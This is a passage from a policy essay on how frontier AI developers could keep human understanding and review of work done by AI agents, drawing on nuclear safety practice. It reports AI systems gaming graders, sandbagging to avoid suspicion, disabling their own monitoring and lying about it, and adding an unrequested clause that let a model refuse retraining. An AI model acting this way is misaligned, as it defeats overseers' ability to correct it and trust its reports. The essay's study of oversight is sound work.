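Lundqvist (2026) gives a small example in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*. Lundqvist was using Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model more willing to accept correction, and asked it to make this attitude believable even in extreme cases. Claude's instructions for generating the documents included an exception, which Lundqvist had not requested, that let a model decline to carry out a change it found abhorrent. The training worked for other beliefs, but the model's consent to objectionable retraining stayed at zero. When Lundqvist asked about the exception, Claude replied that it had added the clause itself and that "the notes and the transcript record no reason for it", then guessed at a reason.

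Lundqvist offers this as "highly anecdotal" evidence that Claude performs worse on tasks it dislikes. It could equally have been an ordinary mistake. Either way, within a week the reason for a choice that ruined the experiment was missing. Lundqvist noticed only because the training failed a test of that behaviour. If the clause had slightly improved the scores, it would probably still be there.

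The problem may grow as agents become better researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that would correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, and tried again to improve its scores. For comparison, 28 experienced people had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests. The agents' best methods did better than the people's, and also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

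Given these results, a developer that required people to devise every change would sometimes release a less honest model than it could have. People can still study methods they did not invent, as engineering students do, but someone has to set aside time for it.

Each gap makes the other worse. A reactor engineer who no longer knows why a wall is a certain thickness can calculate whether a thinner one would be safe. A model developer can't make that kind of calculation, so it depends much more on knowing what earlier staff tried, what went wrong and what they were trying to prevent. If agents now run the experiments and nobody learns from the results, the developer loses its best substitute for a theory.

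### An invented example: replacing a data filter

In an invented case, a developer trains its models on two million example answers. In 2024 an engineer there wrote a filter that discards bad answers before training. One of its rules removes answers that report a check nobody carried out, such as "all tests pass" when no tests were run. Another removes any answer that contains an apology.

A team of agents proposes to replace the filter with a small AI model that rates each answer for honesty on a scale from 0 to 1 and keeps those above 0.7. In trial runs, the score on the company's honesty test rises from 88% to 93%, and the coding score rises slightly. The agents recommend making the change in the next training run. The company's design authority, if it has one, must decide whether to approve it.

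The design authority should first establish what the old filter was for, because the new one may remove a protection that nobody remembers. The engineer still works at the company and recalls that an early model had learned to claim success without doing the work, which explains the rule about checks. Someone else wrote the rule about apologies and has since left, and the commit note for that rule refers to an incident discussion that the company has deleted.

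Next, the design authority needs to know how the new filter would change the data. Without relying on the agents' account, an engineer can run both filters on the same two million answers and find that they disagree about 60,000, which the old filter discards and the new one keeps. The engineer reads a random sample of 200 of these and finds 30 that report a check nobody ran. Those 30 are confident and well written, which may be why the new filter keeps them. The sample suggests that the change would put roughly 6,000 to 12,000 such answers back into the training data.

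The experiment logs and transcripts point to two possible reasons why the honesty score rose. The agents tried 12 thresholds and reported the best result, so part of the improvement could be luck. The same AI model also graded the honesty test and rated the training answers, and might favour the same style of writing in both. The design authority could ask for more trial runs at the chosen threshold, scored by people on an honesty test the agents have never seen. It could also ask for a run that keeps the disputed prompts but gives them better answers, since Google DeepMind's results suggest that replacing an answer may work where deleting it does not.

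Some answers can come only from the model. The transcript does not show why the agents left out the rule about apologies. When asked, an agent replies that apologising is often honest and that the rule was removing good examples. This explanation makes sense, but the agent may have made it up. The design authority should treat it as a suggestion to test, as it should any knowledge held only by an AI system. Comparing a trial run with the rule to one without it would show whether leaving it out does any harm that the company's tests can detect.

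Nobody can say how a model trained on the new data will behave in situations unlike any of the tests. The same was true with the old filter, so this uncertainty doesn't justify rejecting every change, but it is a reason to keep the old filter and data so that the company can go back to them.

On this evidence, the design authority would probably refuse the proposal as it stands. It might accept the new filter if the old rule about unperformed checks were added, and keep the rule about apologies until someone had tested removing it. This decision requires someone who knows that the rule about unperformed checks matters, is suspicious of a five-point rise, and has two or three days to investigate, but that person needn't be an engineer who could have built the new filter.

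### Who can refuse a change?

That decision has little effect if the head of product can overrule it to meet a release date. ONR wants a design authority to be able to reject changes, to be independent of operations and to report to the board. It also wants the people who run a plant to be obliged to tell the design authority about any change that may affect safety. In the filter example, the agents and the teams that use them would need the same obligation, or the design authority might never hear of the proposal.

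The clearest publicly documented powers to refuse are at the top of these companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, sets out how Anthropic assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to develop and release models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management, elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. The company must brief the Trust regularly.

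GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a research organisation's analysis of the version adopted in February 2026, describes a stronger power. Anthropic may sometimes justify going ahead partly by its "marginal" risk, meaning the danger it would add to what other developers are creating anyway. Both the board and the Trust must then approve. This is a real check on a major decision, and it requires the agreement of people who do not manage the company day to day.

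A change to a data filter would presumably never reach either body. An officer with technical staff could deal with such changes, and Anthropic has had a post that might develop into this role. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. But checking whether a company follows its own policy is a different job from judging whether a change to training is sound. The policy might not cover a filter that made the model less honest without anyone noticing.

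In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership made the final decision, and a board committee could review it. An advisory group may be very influential, but ONR asks that a design authority be able to reject a change as well as comment on it. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in summer 2026 does show that someone there can stop training when the reason is serious enough.

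These powers also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes were minor, and the one in April strengthened the Trust. A company should be able to improve its rules as it learns, but if management can rewrite a voluntary policy every few weeks, it may also be able to weaken a design authority's powers when they become inconvenient.

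An inspector could test this authority by asking for the last five training changes refused for safety reasons, with the name of the person who refused each one and what happened next. If there were none, either no proposal warranted refusal or nobody was able to refuse one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A formal power is also of little use if people think they will lose their jobs for using it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

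The researchers disagree. Korbak said he was told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in after its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

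The public facts do not show who is right. A company investigating a break-in has good reasons to control what its staff tell outsiders, since a careless message could reveal a weakness that others might exploit. OpenAI did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled, so nobody outside the company can judge how serious the mishandling was. Both the researchers and OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting their own conduct well.

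The dispute is a problem for a design authority whichever account is true. Its staff need to tell outside reviewers what they know, including things that embarrass the company, and they will hesitate if they don't know what they are allowed to share. A developer could agree in writing at the start of each review what its staff may share, and have a board member settle any disagreement. ONR already expects a licensee to document how it will resolve differences between the design authority and the people who run the plant. It would also be sensible to require the board's consent before management could dismiss the head of the design authority. These measures would make an accusation of leaking easier to check, without protecting someone who had leaked secrets.

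### Ways to narrow the gap

ONR does not expect an existing licensee to have a perfect design authority. It asks for an analysis of the gaps and for reasonable improvements. A frontier developer could approach its own gaps the same way. The developer can do little about the old gap except support research and test carefully. The new gap is easier to narrow because it depends mainly on what people record and study.

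The obvious first step is to write a short note for each important design change, giving the reason, the alternatives, the evidence, the assumptions, and what result would justify reversing the change. An AI agent could draft the note as it worked, while it had the evidence to hand. A named engineer would then check the note against the linked evidence and sign it. Otherwise, the company would soon have thousands of fluent explanations that no one had checked.

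Most of the cost would be engineers' time. Suppose a company merges 2,000 changes a week, of which 40 could noticeably affect how a model behaves. If an engineer spends two hours on each of the 40, the work takes 80 hours a week, about two full-time jobs. A company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI could afford this. Choosing the right 40 is harder, since a one-line change to a filter may matter more than a new program. As at Sizewell C, staff could check a sample of the changes that seemed minor.

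The company would also need to name a different person to answer for each part of the design, such as pre-training data or rewards, one person to oversee the whole design, and a successor for each of them. ONR wants succession plans for specialists and contingency plans for losing key people unexpectedly. Frontier researchers are in great demand, so a developer should expect some to resign at short notice, and dismissals would leave the same gaps. Preparing successors would take a lot of skilled people's time, because each would spend part of the week learning a colleague's work instead of improving the next model.

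A developer could test its records and staff through rebuilding exercises. Twice a year, two engineers might rebuild a component such as the data filter, using the company's records but no AI help. They would then run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 answers. If the versions disagreed about 300, the engineers would have to explain why. They might find a rule that nobody had written down. The exercise could also expose a dependence that staff did not know about, such as Fogbank's dependence on an impurity, particularly if the engineers used newer tools and data than the original team had.

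Each exercise might take the pair two or three weeks, and the result would usually be worse than the component the company already had. Managers would be tempted to cancel the exercises before every major release. The exercises would also cover only small parts of the pipeline, since nobody could rebuild a whole frontier model this way. But the engineers would practice doing the work themselves, which seems valuable given the evidence that people learn less about code when an AI system writes it for them.

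The most demanding test would be to take the model away from the design authority for a week. Its staff would have to decide on several real proposals and investigate a staged incident by using records and ordinary software and consulting each other, though they could work more slowly than usual. An assessor would judge whether their decisions were sound and whether they recognised the questions they couldn't answer.

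This is less artificial than it may seem. A developer will normally have its models available, but it might not after a serious incident. If an incident were worse than the one that led OpenAI to shut down a training service in July 2026, a company might have to stop using the model that wrote most of the code under investigation, because it could no longer trust the model's account of what it had done.

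The trial would delay real changes, possibly including some that would make the model safer, so a company would have to choose the week carefully and let urgent fixes through. It would also be uncomfortable for senior staff who discovered how much they relied on the model. Any proposal they could not judge without it should go on a list for the board, with the name of someone responsible for learning enough to judge the next one like it.

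## Could a frontier developer act as intelligent customer for work done by AI?

A frontier developer could act as intelligent customer for its AI agents if it limited their work to what its staff can check. It would probably do best at specifying tasks and worst at accepting results, because agents produce far more than people can read. Companies usually handle large volumes of work by checking a sample, but sampling depends on assumptions that may not hold when the supplier is an AI.

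If a developer's agents made 10,000 changes to its training pipeline in five weeks, the developer would need all five abilities in ONR's definition of an intelligent customer to stay in charge of those changes.

### Seeing what work is needed

An intelligent customer has to notice where and when it needs work done. This is fairly easy when something visibly goes wrong, such as when a training run crashes or users complain. Agents help because they can watch every run all night.

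A problem is harder to notice when nothing signals it. Suppose the next model will be able to keep notes from one conversation to the next, and none of the company's safety tests covers a model that leaves itself a misleading note. Nothing will alert the company to this gap, so someone has to think of it. An agent might do so if an engineer asked the right question, but the engineer would then have done most of the work of finding the gap.

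Agents also seem poor at recognising when their current approach is wrong. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which two agents dropped their most ambitious targets within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Their own AI reviews identified many of the problems that expert reviewers later raised, but the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings instead of doing different work.

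### Specifying the work

It is easier to specify work for an agent than for most contractors. An engineer can give an agent a long, precise specification and revise it in minutes, while the same process would take weeks with an outside firm. The agent can also restate the task and list anything ambiguous before it starts.

The difficulty is that a specification can leave out important requirements. If an engineer asks an agent to make a slow reward check run faster, the agent might make the check stop reading each answer after 2,000 words. Nearly every score would stay the same, but a model in training could then write anything after that point without it being checked. To prevent this, the engineer would need to specify what must not change as well as what should improve.

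An experiment accidentally showed how much a written rule can help an AI reviewer. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted errors in short programs and asked Claude to review them. Comments in the first version stated the rules that the code was supposed to follow, so Claude could simply compare the two. When Zietsman removed the rules and tried again, Claude missed one of the five errors in every attempt, a method of estimating interest rates that only someone who knew the market's convention would recognise as wrong.

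Specifications also change during the work. ONR wants both sides of a contract to be sure that any variation has a sound basis and that someone has assessed its effect on nuclear safety. With an agent, a variation may be a single line typed by an engineer. The company would have to keep every such line with the finished work, or a reviewer would be checking the result against the wrong instructions. Even clear instructions may not be enough. The two research agents ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to get a review and how long their papers could be. A skipped review is harder to notice than an overlong paper.

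### Setting standards

Software engineers already have standards for ordinary code, and agents can apply them more consistently than tired people. Experiments need standards too, such as how many times to repeat a run and which test data to keep out of training. A developer that employs researchers can set these standards.

A frontier developer may have to prohibit things that a respectable contractor would know not to do. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AI systems routinely train on the test data, play down problems, and "hardcode" test cases, which means writing code that produces the expected answers without doing the work. There is often no outside standard for a model's behaviour. Nobody has established how honest a model must be before release, so the developer sets the pass mark and then judges whether the model has met it.

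Asking an agent what the standard is can be risky. One of Zietsman's programs calculated how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry. The international rule is 30 minutes' worth for a jet and 45 for a piston aircraft, but Zietsman had swapped the two figures. In all five attempts, Claude confidently gave the swapped figures as the official rule and approved the program. Google's Gemini caught the error every time. An engineer who looked up the rule would also have caught it, without knowing much about programming.

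### Supervising the work

A developer can record everything its agents do, so it could supervise them more thoroughly than any nuclear licensee supervises a contractor. But it has too few people to watch them. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents put in about three workdays for each human workday, so its research staff could have followed only about a third of that work live even if they had done nothing else.

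ONR's principle that supervision should match the hazard would help here. So would its expectation that a licensee give a contractor only the kinds of work it has assessed the contractor as competent to do. A developer might let an agent monitor training runs with little supervision but require an engineer to follow the agent's work on reward code step by step.

The timing of supervision matters as much as the amount. A brief check half an hour into a task may be more useful than a careful reading the next morning. An agent that misunderstands its task in the first ten minutes can build on the mistake for eight hours, and its final report will probably look consistent because all of it rests on the same misunderstanding.

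### Accepting work from a sample

ONR expects the intelligent customer to confirm that finished work meets its technical specification and then formally accept it. At 20 minutes each, reading all 10,000 changes would take about 3,300 hours, or 17 engineers working full time for the five weeks. Complicated changes would take longer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* acknowledges that developers are stretched thin and that many changes are skimmed instead of read closely.

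Engineers could instead check a sample. Suppose they choose 300 of the changes at random, read them closely and find no serious defect. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated tests of a smart device. If 1% of all the changes had a serious defect, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the rate of serious defects is no higher than about 1%. As a shortcut, they can divide 3 by the number of changes checked, which gives 3/300, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

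One per cent of 10,000 is 100, so the company could have a spotless sample and still have up to 100 serious defects in its pipeline. Sampling is good at detecting common problems and poor at detecting rare ones:

| Serious defects among the 10,000 changes | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every defect they read. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 2%, or 200 defects. The company could estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting known defects, provided these were as hard to spot as real ones. Finding one real defect in the sample would raise the original bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

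Reading a larger sample lowers the bound on the defect rate slowly. The engineers would have to read about 3,000 changes without finding a defect to bring it down to 0.1%, and the company could still have ten defective changes. Sampling is reasonable for code that draws charts, but the company would have to read every change to reward code, because one mistake there can alter how a model behaves.

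### What the calculation assumes

The engineers must choose the changes at random, because people tend to pick ones that are short or that they already understand. If 2,000 of the changes are labelled "formatting" and nobody picks those, the result covers only the other 8,000. Software can draw the sample after the agents have finished, so that neither the staff nor the agents know in advance which changes someone will read.

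The records must also be complete and accurate. If an agent changes a setting directly on a running machine, the change may never appear on the list from which the company draws its sample. If reviewers rely on the agent's description of a change to decide what to look for, that description must be accurate.

Finally, sampling requires that defective work be as likely to be checked as any other work. When an inspector opens one valve in every 30, a faulty valve is as likely to be opened as a sound one. But an agent that could predict what reviewers look at might, deliberately or not, be less careful with the rest. Sampling also misses some defects that are spread over several changes. For example, one agent might lower a threshold and another might remove the warning that would have shown the effect. A reviewer who read either change alone would find nothing wrong with it.

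Even when all these assumptions hold, the result applies only to those five weeks. It provides little assurance about the next five if the company has switched to a new model.

### Training that teaches models to please the grader

Human contractors can break the same assumptions. BAE did not disclose how many hazards it had left open on the Nimrod, and the project team failed to question its work. AI agents may also break them because their training rewards whatever scores well. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader (the automatic process that scores its answers) will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

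Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and its users or leaders preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers gave both copies ordinary coding tasks that did not mention either preference. If the copies wrote in different styles, each following its supposed grader, the model gave more weight to the grader's preferences than to the people's.

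The researchers used documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. The method identified the right target in most cases, though it worked less well for the model trained to please users.

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against leaders instead, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority.

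Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
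|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore very honest or very dishonest depending on whether it thought honesty would score well or badly. A similar difference appeared in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

These results come from unreleased versions of a model that is now old, and safety training might have changed them. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise during training was smaller and less certain. But developers have increased their use of reinforcement learning since then, and Højmark and colleagues also collected examples from newer models. For instance, a Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

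When an intelligent customer has someone review a sample of the agents' work, that reviewer is another grader. If agents learn that reviewers look closely at test results and commit notes, they may make those excellent whether or not the rest of the work is good. Using review outcomes as a reward in training would make this worse, because it would train agents to pass review. The company would have to keep those outcomes out of training, and so lose a useful source of feedback.

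The records may not be safe either. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Most defects in agents' work are probably still ordinary mistakes, which sampling handles well, but the company can't use the sample to establish this.

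### What AI reviewers add

AI systems can review every change, which people cannot. After Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, the share of its code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reports that a review takes about 20 minutes on average and that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A person still decides whether to approve each change. These figures suggest the comments are worth reading, but they do not measure how many defects the reviewer misses.

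In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how often AI reviewers accept faulty code. They gave three current Claude models 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests of a standard benchmark, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting in the study, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. Each review typically took less than a minute and cost about 12 cents.

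These defects were unusually hard to find, since they had already got past one set of tests. For 32 of the 55, the stricter test may have required more than the original request did, so some of the apparent misses may have been sound judgements. On the other hand, Shen and Zhang work for a firm whose product relies on AI review, so they had little reason to make AI review look bad.

Suppose 100 of the invented company's 10,000 changes have serious defects. At these rates, Opus could review all 10,000 for about $1,200 and would catch roughly 55 of the 100, but it would also reject about 570 sound changes. At 20 minutes per rejection, engineers would need over 200 hours to check some 620 rejections for real defects, and 45 defects would remain. The rates are rough because they come from so few changes, and Anthropic's experience suggests that false alarms can be much rarer. Even so, the AI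 review would remove more defects than reading 300 random changes, which would turn up about three.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

If two reviewers each miss half of all defects and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. If they miss the same defects, the second reviewer catches nothing new. Asking the same model to review a change again may therefore help little. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the changes a second time, it gave the same verdict on every one.

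Models from different companies also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues also showed that a model marking other models' answers overrates models weaker than itself, because it gives credit for any mistake it would have made too.

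Those results came from older models answering multiple-choice questions, but there is some evidence from reviews too. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude had apparently written. Two separate reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 57%. However, two reviews by the other company's best model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker model from another company was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

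Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that it also matters which model reviews which. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review and correct the solutions without running them. Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that worked from 72% to 90%. GPT-5.5's review of Claude's programs lowered the share from 91% to 83%, because it broke more working programs than it repaired. When Claude reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three. A company that used GPT-5.5 as an independent check on Claude would have ended up with worse code, unless it had limited the reviewer to comments.

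A checker from another developer therefore helps somewhat, if it is about as capable as the model that did the work. A frontier developer may not want to show its training code to a rival. The developer could instead run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own computers, but that model would often be a weaker checker.

Using several models does not help when they all lack the same piece of information. One of Zietsman's programs broke a rule about the order in which hospitals record diagnoses. Four AI reviewers from three model families each checked it five times, and none noticed the error. Zietsman's experiments were small and the errors artificial. But a company's private decisions about how its models should behave are even harder for an outside model to know than a published hospital rule, so the reviewer needs the specification as well as the code.

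### Work that a machine can check

In formal mathematics, a person can accept a result without knowing how it was found. A proof checker, such as Lean, takes a statement and a proof written in a strict formal language and checks that each step follows from the ones before. If an AI system produces a proof of 100,000 steps that no one has read, a mathematician can still accept it after reading the statement and running the checker. The checker will reject a false proof whether the AI system was honest, careless or trying to please a grader.

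The same method works for some software. An agent could write a fast sorting program along with a proof that it always puts a list in order. A person would still have to examine the statement being proved closely. If it required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, so it must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. The specification problem remains, but the statement is short enough for one person to think through. The company would need staff who could read such statements but would no longer need anyone to follow the proofs.

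Little of a frontier model's development has this kind of specification. Engineers could write one for programs that move, compress or sort data, and for the rules about which agents may open which files. They could perhaps prove that a reward check never gives a score above the maximum. But nobody can yet state in a formal language what it means for a model to be honest, for a set of training examples to be good, or for one training method to be better than another. A proof that the reward code meets its specification would not show that the reward teaches the right behaviour.

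An executable specification is a weaker substitute than a proof, but it can be used for more of the work. It consists of examples with required results, which a computer can run. For example, it might require a reward of zero for any answer that reports a test run when the log shows none. It covers only the cases that someone thought of, rather than every case that a proof's statement describes. Such specifications caught every error in Zietsman's experiments, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because whoever planted the errors already knew what the specifications had to catch.

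### Hold points

For the rest of the work, a developer would have to rely on how the work is organised. Engineers on construction projects use hold points, stages at which work must stop until a named person releases it. An agent's hold points might come after it restates the task, before it changes any reward or safety test, and before it starts an expensive training run. The developer would then find misunderstandings while they were still easy to correct.

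If a company ran 20 substantial projects a week, each with three hold points that took an engineer half an hour to review, the reviews would take 30 hours a week. Waiting for the reviews would take longer. An agent that reached a hold point at six in the evening might have to stop until nine the next morning, and three such delays would add almost two days to a project. The company could reduce the lost time by giving the agent other work in the meantime or by having staff in several time zones.

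### Review graded by consequence

The company could read the most consequential changes closely and sample the rest. Extending the earlier estimate for design notes to all 2,000 changes a week gives a plausible division:

| Type of change | Number a week | Time for each | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could noticeably affect how a model behaves | 40 | 2 hours | 80 |
| Could affect results indirectly, such as changes to how a program loads data | 260 | 20 minutes | 87 |
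| Everything else | 1,700, of which engineers read a random 60 | 20 minutes | 20 |

This comes to 187 hours, the work of nearly five full-time engineers. The weekly samples of 60 add up to 300 in five weeks. If reviewers found no defects in those 300, the defect rate among the least consequential changes would be at most about 1%, or 2% if the reviewers caught only half of the defects.

The company should not let agents decide which category a change belongs to, because an agent could get its work accepted faster by calling it minor. Simple rules would be safer, such as treating any change to a file that calculates rewards as consequential. The company could also let an AI reviewer move a change into a higher category, but never into a lower one.

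### Independent acceptance tests

People, rather than the agents doing the work, could write tests from the specification, preferably before the work starts. Some of the scientists in The Decoder's account of AI-written research software built independent tests instead of letting the models judge their own accuracy. In one project, agents rewrote a statistics package to run two to 20 times faster, but at first they got two of the more advanced methods wrong. The mistakes would have been hard to notice from the results alone. In one case, an agent had inverted a control setting.

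The tests must stay where the agents cannot reach them. In one of Zietsman's experiments, Gemini found the specification files on the computer and read them before answering, so Zietsman had to repeat the test with access blocked. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the secret tests it would face.

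If a good set of tests takes an engineer three days and the company needs ten sets a quarter, the work will take about half of one engineer's time. The company would also have to replace the tests regularly, because each failure reported to an agent reveals a little about what the test contains. After enough attempts, the agent could pass without having solved the underlying problem.

### Limiting output to what people can review

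The most expensive arrangement is to limit agents' output to what the company can check. If the review queue grew longer than, say, a week, the agents would have to wait or do work that did not affect the models. Without this limit, the other arrangements would probably weaken over time, because engineers facing a growing queue will spend less time on each change.

If the agents could make 6,000 changes a week but the company could properly handle only 2,000, a project that needed all the changes would take three times as long. The real delay would probably be much shorter. METR estimates that AI roughly doubled Anthropic's pace of improvement, but code per engineer rose far more, which suggests that companies could do without many of the changes. Managers would have to decide which ones they wanted, and many might not be worth two hours of an engineer's time.

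The company should set the limit in hours of review. If it limited the number of changes instead, agents or the engineers directing them could stay under the limit by combining ten small changes into one large one, which would be harder to review.

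## Do current AI rules ask for this, and does the nuclear model fit?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not require a frontier developer to show that its staff understand the models it builds. They mostly require documents. The EU goes furthest, because it also expects companies to assign responsibility for risks and to give enough resources to the people responsible. In Britain, MPs and ministers have proposed closer supervision of developers but have said little about what a developer's own staff must know.

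A company can have good documents and a named person in charge without understanding its design. In the release case, it could publish a thorough report on the new model's safety tests and name the executive who approved it, even though no one on staff could explain why the failure count fell. A regulator would probably discover this only by questioning people, as ONR's inspectors did at Sizewell C when they doubted the company's training records. An AI agent can now write a good compliance document in minutes, so paperwork is weaker evidence of understanding than it was when the writer had to know the subject.

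### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. Companies can meet these duties by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to demand access to a model or order its recall, were to begin on 2 August 2026.

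Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework for managing severe risks and reports to the EU's AI Office on each model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what could make that explanation invalid, and how the company decided to go ahead. Such a report is quite similar to a safety case. The company must also describe any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office should learn whether one model helped build the next, but it may not learn how much of that work people understood.

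The Act requires technical documentation covering the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. ONR expects a design authority to know the same things. But a company has some freedom to decide which choices are "key". For example, few companies would have thought to list the clause that Lundqvist's agent added without being asked, even though it ruined an experiment.

Signatories also commit to defining who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level of the company, and to giving those people adequate staff, money, computing power and information. This is the nearest equivalent in AI regulation to the "adequate financial and human resources" in nuclear licence condition 36. But the commitment doesn't extend to responsibility for the design, so a company could name someone to manage the risk of biological weapons and still have nobody responsible for the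 filter on its training data.

The Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a company about its internal testing and safeguards. An official could use this to ask an engineer why a safety score had improved, but being unable to answer would not breach the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act also required companies to ensure sufficient "AI literacy" among staff who operate AI systems. That duty concerns general competence in using AI, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on public authorities to encourage AI literacy training.

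### California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer assesses models, reduces risks, protects its systems and institutes "internal governance controls". But the law does not specify which posts must exist or what the people in them must know.

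The law may still be useful, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. If a company's framework required a named engineer to be able to explain every change to its reward code, the state could enforce that requirement. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, so the law gives it little reason to volunteer such a rule.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents the approach as a first step that lets the state gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk. Both assessments seem right. Disclosure is a sensible way to start when officials know little about the companies, but officials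 will learn little about what staff understand unless they ask.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version required developers to designate senior compliance personnel. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that the amended law instead requires developers to publish a framework, much like California's, that covers internal governance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also omits outside audits, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours.

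Losing the compliance post matters less than losing the audits. A compliance officer checks whether the company has followed its rules and may know nothing about training methods, whereas an outside auditor could have asked engineers to explain their decisions. The state could still add detail later, because the law gives rulemaking power to a new state office (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

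### British proposals

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models. The government's AI Security Institute tests them, but only with the developers' cooperation.

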